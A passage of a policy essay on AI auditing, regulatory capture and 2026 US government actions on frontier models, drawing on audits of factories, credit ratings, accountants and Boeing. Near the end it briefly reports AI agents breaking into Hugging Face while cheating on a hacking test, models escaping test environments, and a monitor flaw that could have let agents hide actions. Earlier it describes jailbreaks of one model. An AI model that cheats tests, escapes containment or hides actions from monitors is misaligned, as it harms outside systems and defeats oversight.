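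Thierer and Chilson fear a regulator that hears mainly from one industry, rather than from all of them as Ball does. These dangers partly offset each other, since a group finds it harder to win over an agency when its opponents are also lobbying. Ball's worry also depends on the agency having a broad mandate. An agency that could judge only whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons would have little to offer lawyers or schools. Ball says such risks arise with almost any regulation, but he thinks they are especially acute for a technology with so many uses.

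Since Ball wrote, at least one large AI company has asked for rules that might hinder its competitors. In June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory federal testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had genuine safety concerns but also a business interest, since such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and might keep cheaper Chinese models out of the US market.

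Other lobbying went the opposite way. The draft order that the president withdrew in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. He reportedly dropped it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final version allowed 30 days. Officials and industry advisers had called 90 days too burdensome, according to the Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight of AI*.

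These press reports are some evidence that companies helped cause the retreat. But the companies used their influence to shorten a review, whereas Stigler would have expected them to seek a review that kept rivals out.

### The withheld models of June 2026

The final order, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom they could choose with the government, received it.

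Ten days later, the government used a different power to stop a release. Anthropic had launched two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

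In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given their evidence only orally. The concern was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

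In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same, so the jailbreak had revealed no special danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), British government testers had separately reported a jailbreak that drew malicious answers from Fable 5 within hours and, after two more days, sometimes got it to take several harmful steps. It was unclear whether their work influenced the decision in Washington.

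The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

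In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began with 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

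Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary. But a source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said officials had cautioned the company against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9, after what Altman called "many changes" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

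### Was approval at fault?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". It argues that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Companies therefore can't plan ahead or challenge a decision, and an administration could hold up the models of a company it dislikes. Cato expects any agency with power over releases to suffer from capture and political interference, and says even the FDA could order extra reviews for political reasons.

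Cato analyst Juan Londoño partly anticipated this when the president signed the order. He called it a step in the right direction but warned that the NSA's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Anthropic was a plausible target. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That dispute doesn't prove that the export controls were a punishment, and the government also held back an OpenAI model.

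However, most of Cato's complaints are about how the White House acted. An approval regime can publish its criteria, give written reasons and hear appeals. Cato grants that the FDA has an established process, answers to Congress and has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Anthropic drew the same distinction. It objected to the directive but still wants the government to have a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. Cato also asks Congress to set up a regime by law, though it doesn't want one modelled on the FDA.

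The June decisions did not apply the executive order either. The agencies had until August 1 to set the threshold for covered models, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes, and the action against Fable 5 relied on export controls. Cato is right that a "voluntary" scheme means little if officials can stop a release by other means. But officials improvised the June decisions before their own test was ready, so the decisions are weak evidence of how a regulator with a legal mandate would behave.

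Criteria would be harder to publish for AI than for medicines. Anthropic says the industry has no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easy the technique is to discover. If the government adopted this scale, the companies would have written the standard that officials apply to them. The NSA's classified test would give companies less influence, but outsiders couldn't check whether officials used it fairly.

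The episode is also poor evidence of capture, because officials were imposing their will on companies, whereas capture means companies influencing officials. Both could happen at once if a company persuaded officials to delay a competitor's model. A report from Amazon did lead to the action against Fable 5, but Amazon then helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, and neither Anthropic nor Cato accuses Amazon of a commercial motive.

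The White House did act quickly, stopping Fable 5 three days after release, and OpenAI's full launch came about two weeks after its limited one. The FDA's reviews take much longer, but some of that time goes to the procedures that Cato found missing. Stigler cited a study of such procedures in the natural gas market, which found that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of the expense and delay of federal reviews. An AI regulator that published its criteria, explained its decisions and heard appeals would be fairer than the White House was in June, but it would probably also be slower.

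## The case that the design of the audit matters most

On a third view, a sector's exposure to capture and delay depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, how much the auditor can see, and who punishes a bad audit. The sector's age is a poor guide, because a new sector could start with good arrangements and an old one could keep bad ones for decades.

The FDA, a long-established regulator, uses very different audit designs, as a survey by Raji and colleagues shows. In one of its programs, the maker of a medical device chooses and pays a private auditor, who therefore has a client to keep. When someone complains about a clinical trial, the agency itself chooses and pays the auditors, so they don't depend on the audited party for business.

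### Nine regimes compared

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI. They began with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation (judged by patents), and picked typical products or security systems within them. Eight of the regimes are American, and the ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

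They scored each regime as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on seven factors, using a rough measure for each:

- **Uncertainty of the risk:** how long the international technical standards are, and how many are still in development.
- **Harm to third parties:** how a national risk register rates the most relevant disaster.
- **Cost of verification:** how invasive the checks have to be.
- **Sensitivity of information:** how strictly governments classify the documents an auditor needs.
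- **Market concentration:** the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. For AI, they assumed two companies with 25% each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, a high score.
- **Rarity of skills:** what the specialists earn.
- **Public attention:** the number of search results on Google News.

| Regime | Average score | Factors scored high |
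|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Harm, sensitivity, concentration, attention |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | Verification, sensitivity, concentration |
| Medical software | 2.29 | Harm, verification, skills, attention |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | Concentration, attention |
| Cybersecurity of defense contractors | 1.86 | Sensitivity, concentration |
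| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Harm, sensitivity |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | None |
| Listed companies' accounts | 1.43 | None |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Sensitivity |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Depends on how the industry and its risks develop |

Stein and colleagues call the first four factors "criticality". Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration are high. In aviation, officials help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

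The likely explanation is a trade-off between independence and efficiency. A government inspector doesn't need the company's business, but a public body can't hire quickly when work piles up. Private auditors can expand more easily, but are more open to auditor capture. Independence is worth some delay when a mistake could kill strangers, while efficiency matters more when thousands of similar gadgets need a routine test. Market concentration also matters, because a few large companies need fewer audits, which a public body can manage.

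Stein and colleagues describe what governments do. They did not measure whether it works, but assumed that a regime is effective when the auditor suits the risk. Some of their measures are also weak. Credit ratings, for example, scored low on harm to third parties despite the 2008 crisis, because the closest entry in the risk register was a technical failure at a retail bank. Trusting that score would have meant leaving ratings to private firms, as governments did.

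Aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, but a regime can look public while delegating much of the work to the company, as happened with the 737 MAX. The nine cases also leave out medicines, so they are little guide to how the FDA's drug reviews would rank.

### Choosing an auditor for one model

From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule for choosing an auditor:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risk is severe or uncertain, the information sensitive or the checking costly, the auditor must be independent of the company.
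2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers: a public body, a specialist whom the government appoints, a firm that the company hires, or the company's own staff.

Anthropic's Fable 5 came after the rule and is a good test of it. An audit might have to establish whether attackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking.

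Auditing Anthropic's models for jailbreaks is critical for four reasons, which together mean that the auditor should be independent of the company. A working jailbreak is dangerous information in itself, and finding one takes experts who work largely by hand. The risk is uncertain because there is no agreed severity scale, and most victims of a hack would be people outside the company.

Efficiency is less of an obstacle than it would be for radio devices, because only a handful of companies build such models and a public body would have few to examine. But each audit would be demanding. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, within one to three years, an expert attempt to break a model's safeguards could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. By comparison, SecureBio had four days with Astra. The skills are also expensive. The salary figures behind the scores are $150,000 to $182,000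 for an AI engineer and $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant.

Under this rule, the tester should therefore be a public body, probably working with outside specialists it appoints. In June 2026, such a body could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models, as Anthropic did, but without a stake in the result.

Other audits of the same model could go to private firms. Running a standard set of questions takes one to three people about a week and reveals little secret information. An audit of how Anthropic manages risk would mostly involve reading documents and interviewing staff, as in many other industries. Private firms could also check most of the company's security under public supervision, though some security information may be too sensitive to share with them. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division between public and private auditors for advanced AI in general.

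But the rule needs an estimate of the risk before anyone has done the audit. Stein and colleagues could not say how much harm to expect from AI, so its possible scores run from just above the score for credit ratings to above the score for nuclear plants. A company that thinks its model is fairly harmless can use the same rule to argue for a private auditor, and it knows more about the model than anyone else.

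Public auditing would also require many more people. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 US officials who audit aviation and 1,200 who audit medical devices, and suggest that AI would need hundreds. These estimates are rough. For company accounts, for instance, they include two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission and none of the PCAOB's inspectors.

A public body would also be vulnerable to capture. Stein and colleagues rate such bodies as highly independent because the public scrutinizes them, but Stigler expected industries to win over agencies of this kind. The comparison by Stein and colleagues can't settle this disagreement because it measures how much officials are involved, not whom their decisions favour. They leave regulatory capture to future research.

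### What makes an audit hard to bend

Raji and colleagues studied how audits go wrong by comparing 13 audit schemes, in fields from nursing homes to children's toys, and reviewing studies of what improves an audit. Ten were third-party audits. The audited company chose and paid the auditor in six of these, and a regulator did so in the other four.

All ten gave the auditor privileged access, for example to patient records or a factory floor. AI auditors often have no such right. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired an outside firm to audit it. The firm reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not independently test HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit on such terms may be no better than a company's check on itself.

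Auditors can also lack adequate access in older sectors. One study found that PwC's monitoring audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Another followed 205 English hospitals and found that patients thought they were cleaner during inspection periods. Surprise visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care than announced ones, although announced visits may be better at exposing organizational problems.

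An auditor's independence depends on familiarity with the company as well as on pay. Raji and colleagues find strong evidence that auditors are less accurate when the company they audit selects and pays them. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. Changing the auditor regularly might help, but a new auditor has to learn how the company works. Studies of rotation among financial auditors give mixed results, and only two of the 13 schemes require it.

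Even honest auditors need training and clear standards. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomized trial then found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. However, very detailed standards can make audits worse, because auditors may tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

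This evidence is the best support for the design view, because the same faults appear in sectors of very different ages. It also shows that AI auditing is behind today, because AI auditors lack the access that every third-party scheme in the survey provides. A legislature could give them that access without waiting for the field to mature. But Raji and colleagues warn that their selection of studies is incomplete and that the parts of an audit may work only in combination. For example, more access to a model would do little good if the auditor were afraid to report the findings.

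### A board, an inspector or a market

Several proposals go beyond the single audit to address who should oversee all the auditors. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) call for a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, because they think fixed standards can do harm. If a rule sets a maximum risk score, for example, companies have a reason to save money by getting as close to it as they can. If the test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score higher because it was trained on them.

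The board would set broad principles and some minimum rules, then issue guidance as new cases arose, much as the US accounting standards board does. Companies, regulators, auditors, the public and people harmed by AI systems would all take part. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report a dangerous fault even if the company fixes it before release. A company that relied on the auditor to find the fault has shown that its own checks are poor, and fixing one fault doesn't remove others like it.

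Such a board could stop companies from writing the tests they have to pass. But it would offer guidance and leave enforcement to others, so a company could still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself solve regulatory capture.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would have more power. It would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, and its standards would need final government approval. It could inspect AI auditors, fine them and take away their accreditation. It could check an audit, for example, by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access and then comparing their conclusions. It could also pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

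Brundage and colleagues expect that companies and governments might try to capture the oversight body. They therefore want a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, funding from several sources, and strict rules on conflicts of interest. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove board members. This would make it harder for any one government to control the body, though the governments would first have to agree on how to run it.

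This proposal has a working precedent in the PCAOB. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that its inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Another study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. But PCAOB inspectors can check audits against detailed standards, and inspectors of AI audits would have much less to check them against. The proposed body would also need legislation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that customers, investors and insurers could put pressure on AI companies in the meantime.

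In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private regulators compete for AI companies' business. Governments would decide what outcomes they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

They illustrate the idea with the risk that somebody uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

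1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company.
2. A group of experts defines the goal, such as high confidence that attackers could not get significant help from the model in making certain toxins.
3. Red-teaming companies submit their methods, and the experts decide which ones deserve a licence.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it and may later switch to another.
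5. The experts keep testing the licensed companies' work, refine the requirements, and suspend or revoke the licence of any company that falls short.

The main purpose of using private regulators is to reduce delay. Hadfield and Clark argue that lawmakers can't turn broad goals into technical tests quickly enough, and that government engineers lack the incentives to invent new ones. A private regulator with a better or cheaper test could win customers and attract investors. AI companies already develop such tests, but under this scheme the government would decide what counts as success, instead of the companies' own managers.

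A looser version uses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government accredits to verify AI companies' safety practices. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, proposes making participation voluntary for developers and giving those who take part some protection from liability. This resembles Ball's proposal for private governance. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, argues that the arrangement would keep technical findings separate from political decisions.

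### Whether competition would reward lenient auditors

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that IVOs would compete to be quick and cheap. A developer would have little reason to choose a stricter one, so each IVO would do the minimum the government required. Some of the developer's customers might prefer light checks, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The buyer of a building, by contrast, usually wants strict fire rules.

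His main precedent is the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which also had government certification. Banks paid them to rate bundles of loans and could go to a more compliant agency if one refused a top grade. A strict agency would have lost business immediately. The penalties for leniency came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

Delaying punishment makes leniency more profitable for an IVO. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict verdict would cost an IVO a client worth $10 million, and that losing its licence would cost it $50 million. If the government punished leniency at once, leniency would pay only when the chance of punishment was below 10/50, or 20%. If the punishment came ten years later and the IVO discounted future money at 10% a year, the $50 million loss would be worth only 50/1.1¹⁰, or about $19 million, today. Leniency would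 then pay whenever the chance of punishment was below about 52%.

Governments may also hesitate to impose the penalty. Clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, but Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. The auditors of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000.

Hadfield and Clark's design addresses much of this. They agree that private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency, but not on quality, because any regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. The government would check continually rather than wait for a disaster. It could, for example, look for money laundering in random samples of transactions from the banks that a private regulator oversees. In the example above, frequent checks would make punishment more likely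 and quicker. The checks would also have to be compulsory for developers, as Hadfield and Clark propose. Under Fathom's opt-in version, a developer that disliked strict checks could stay out and forgo the protection from liability.

This answer is convincing where harm is frequent and easy to count. A government can see within months whether the self-driving cars under one regulator have too many accidents. But it can't wait for biological attacks to happen before judging a regulator, so its experts would have to decide whether the regulator's tests were good enough. That would take much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply, and Guha and colleagues found no federal agency with the resources to audit AI. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need technical experts and a believable threat to revoke licences.

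That threat is harder to believe because there are so few frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark want several regulators in each field, with enough business to support them all, and suggest that governments might limit each one's market share. But if three regulators divided six developers equally, each would have two clients and might lose half its income by offending one of them. Revoking one regulator's licence would leave only two for the whole industry.

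Scholl also considers assigning auditors at random, a reform discussed for the rating agencies, but he thinks it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Stein and colleagues' account of auditors suggests a way round this. Auditors can win more work by being lenient if the company picks them, but by doing the work well if the government appoints them. A government could therefore assign IVOs to developers and give more audits to the IVOs with the best records.

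The IVOs would still compete, but for the government's approval. Officials would need to be able to recognize a good audit and to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit, a conflict of interest that Stein and colleagues find among many publicly appointed auditors today. Appointment would also bring politics back into the audit. An administration in a dispute with an AI company, as the White House was with Anthropic in June 2026, would choose the people who judge whether that company's models are safe.

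## Do auditors bend to the companies they audit?

The strongest evidence on auditor capture comes from a two-year randomized trial with factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned factories to different kinds of audit. Most research on auditors compares companies that chose their own, so a lenient auditor's clients may differ from a strict auditor's in many other ways.

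### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to file an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and reports to both the plant and the regulator.

The rules already contained several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

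But plants could still shop around for a favourable report. They said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. So many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The existing system continued at 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

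1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

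The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the auditor's reading with the college's:

score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings for a pollutant vary. In an invented example, an auditor reports 28 milligrams per litre of organic waste in the water, just under the legal limit of 30, and the college then finds 89. The standard deviation for this pollutant was 203, so the score is (28 − 89) ÷ 203, or −0.30, which was also the average score under the old system. A perfect match scores zero. For the bonus, the researchers averaged an auditor's scores separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results.

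Auditors' reports under the old system were largely fictional. For particles in chimney gas, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings. If plants had been aiming for that range, or the regulator had chosen a limit that suited the industry, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too.

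Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives and didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. It was incomplete, since particle readings under the new system still clustered below the limit more than the backcheck readings did.

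The plants with the new audits also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator, which tended to save its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Those penalties were a credible threat, since about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the trial.

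The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If a plant can still pick its auditor, for example, the auditor has a reason to seem lenient even with backchecks. If assigned auditors earn too little to cover their costs, they may still skip the measurements. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped at the plants with the new audits just when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year might explain the jump.

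### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator can have the same motive as the old auditors in Gujarat even if it receives no money. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she wrote two laws on auditors, but it is plausible because an evaluator without access to frontier models has little to evaluate. The ordinary rules in Gujarat also show that certification and forced rotation may do little good while the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

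The effect is unlikely to be as large in AI audits. A college could check an auditor's reading by putting the same instrument in the same chimney a few days later, but two honest evaluators might disagree about how inclined a model is to deceive people. Backchecks would work better for narrower claims, such as whether a filter blocks a known jailbreak.

Random assignment is also harder with so few evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing much the same job, but AI evaluators specialize, and a biology group can't readily replace one that studies hacking. A more truthful report might also have less effect on an AI company than on a factory, because no regulator could respond by cutting off the company's electricity.

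The kind of dishonesty also differs. Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up readings, while critics of AI evaluations mostly worry about what evaluators never get to see or choose to leave out. Backchecks of the published results would miss these gaps.

### Bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its ratings of company bonds and began charging the issuers, the companies that sold the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings before and after the change with those given to the same bonds by Moody's, a rival that already charged issuers.

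While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the bond was of lower quality.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* reinterprets these results, finding that after agencies began to charge issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits later. The paper suggests this is because a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information.

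Better information could explain much of the rise in S&P's ratings, but it less obviously explains why they rose only where the conflict of interest was greater. Both studies are relevant to AI because AI evaluators also learn more when a company cooperates. A law that guaranteed access could preserve that benefit without making evaluators depend on the company's goodwill.

The evidence on ratings before the 2008 crisis is less flattering to the agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, so the agency had better judgement available than it used. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Moody's employees later testified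 to Congress that after the company went public, managers encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share.

In another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that many observers think neither reputation nor the threat of a fine is enough to counter the pressure to please issuers.

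Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sees the same danger in AI audits. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, which resembles the central fund in Gujarat. But with a common fund alone, the company could still choose whom the fund pays.

### Enron and the inspectors

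The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen could have lost both sources of income if it displeased Enron's managers. Andersen staff also destroyed documents about Enron as investigators closed in. One scandal can't show that the fees caused the bad audits, since other accounting firms sold consulting to their clients without a comparable disaster.

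The 2002 law that created the PCAOB restricted what other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for their own audits. Duflo and colleagues write that three former heads of the SEC also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out of the law.

Studies of the PCAOB suggest that inspection helps even when companies pay their own auditors. Some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with others who weren't. In 2016 he reported that those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to disclose weak internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial because countries that admit inspectors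 may differ in other ways from those that don't. But the auditors generally did not choose whether their government would cooperate, which removes one source of bias.

Inspectors can be compromised too. The accounting firm KPMG recruited people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in its internal exams. The Gujarat backchecks relied on surprise, which the PCAOB lost when its lists leaked. An inspectorate for AI auditors would have the same weakness if its staff hoped for jobs at the firms they inspected.

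### Boeing's certifiers

In aviation, the people who check a company's work may even be its own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. An agency official said in 2019 that by the previous year it was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

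Boeing surveyed its certifying employees in 2016, and congressional investigators later released the results. Of those who responded, 39% reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

These figures don't show that pressure led anyone to approve the faulty software. American airlines had an excellent safety record in years when the FAA delegated heavily, so delegation doesn't always fail. Part of the problem was missing information. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. An independent inspector misled in the same way might also have missed the fault.

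The Boeing case is therefore about access as well as independence. An outside auditor can find out what a company has concealed only if employees can speak to the auditor safely. Safe access to employees has become one of the main points of dispute about embedded evaluators in AI.

### The promise of employee-level access

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also escaped from test environments and got into outside organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

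Nine days later, GovAI, an AI policy research group, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper argues that such access would help evaluators judge the risks that depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate serious concerns.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,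 but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

This is good evidence that evaluators can find and report embarrassing faults while working on a company's premises. But the terms limited what outsiders learned. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could edit to remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed.

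The companies have a reason for such restrictions. CNA reports that developers worry an evaluator who moves between AI companies could carry one company's secrets to another. Accounting firms have handled confidential information from competing clients for decades, so the problem has solutions, but an AI company could lose much of its lead if somebody copied its training methods.

### Anthropic's business partner

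Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads it. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies also have a wider partnership. Congress tried to reduce this second kind of conflict in financial auditing after Enron. A harsh report could put both the evaluation work and the partnership at risk. That gives Accenture a motive to be lenient, though nobody has shown that it has acted on it.

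More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, signed an open letter in September asking for stricter terms for embedded evaluators. They wanted these evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked for full editorial control over findings, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and the same access as a company's own safety staff. They wanted each company to admit several evaluation groups so that the public would not have to rely on one.

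Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Such pilots would address the letter's objection to commercial ties better than the Accenture arrangement does, although Anthropic would still choose the non-profits.

An auditor that takes no fee may still give the company some control over what is published. METR was not paid for its recent assessment of whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, although METR approved the final text. According to Tom's Guide, METR disclosed both the lack of payment and Anthropic's editing role, so readers can at least take the company's involvement into account.

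### OpenAI's four assessors

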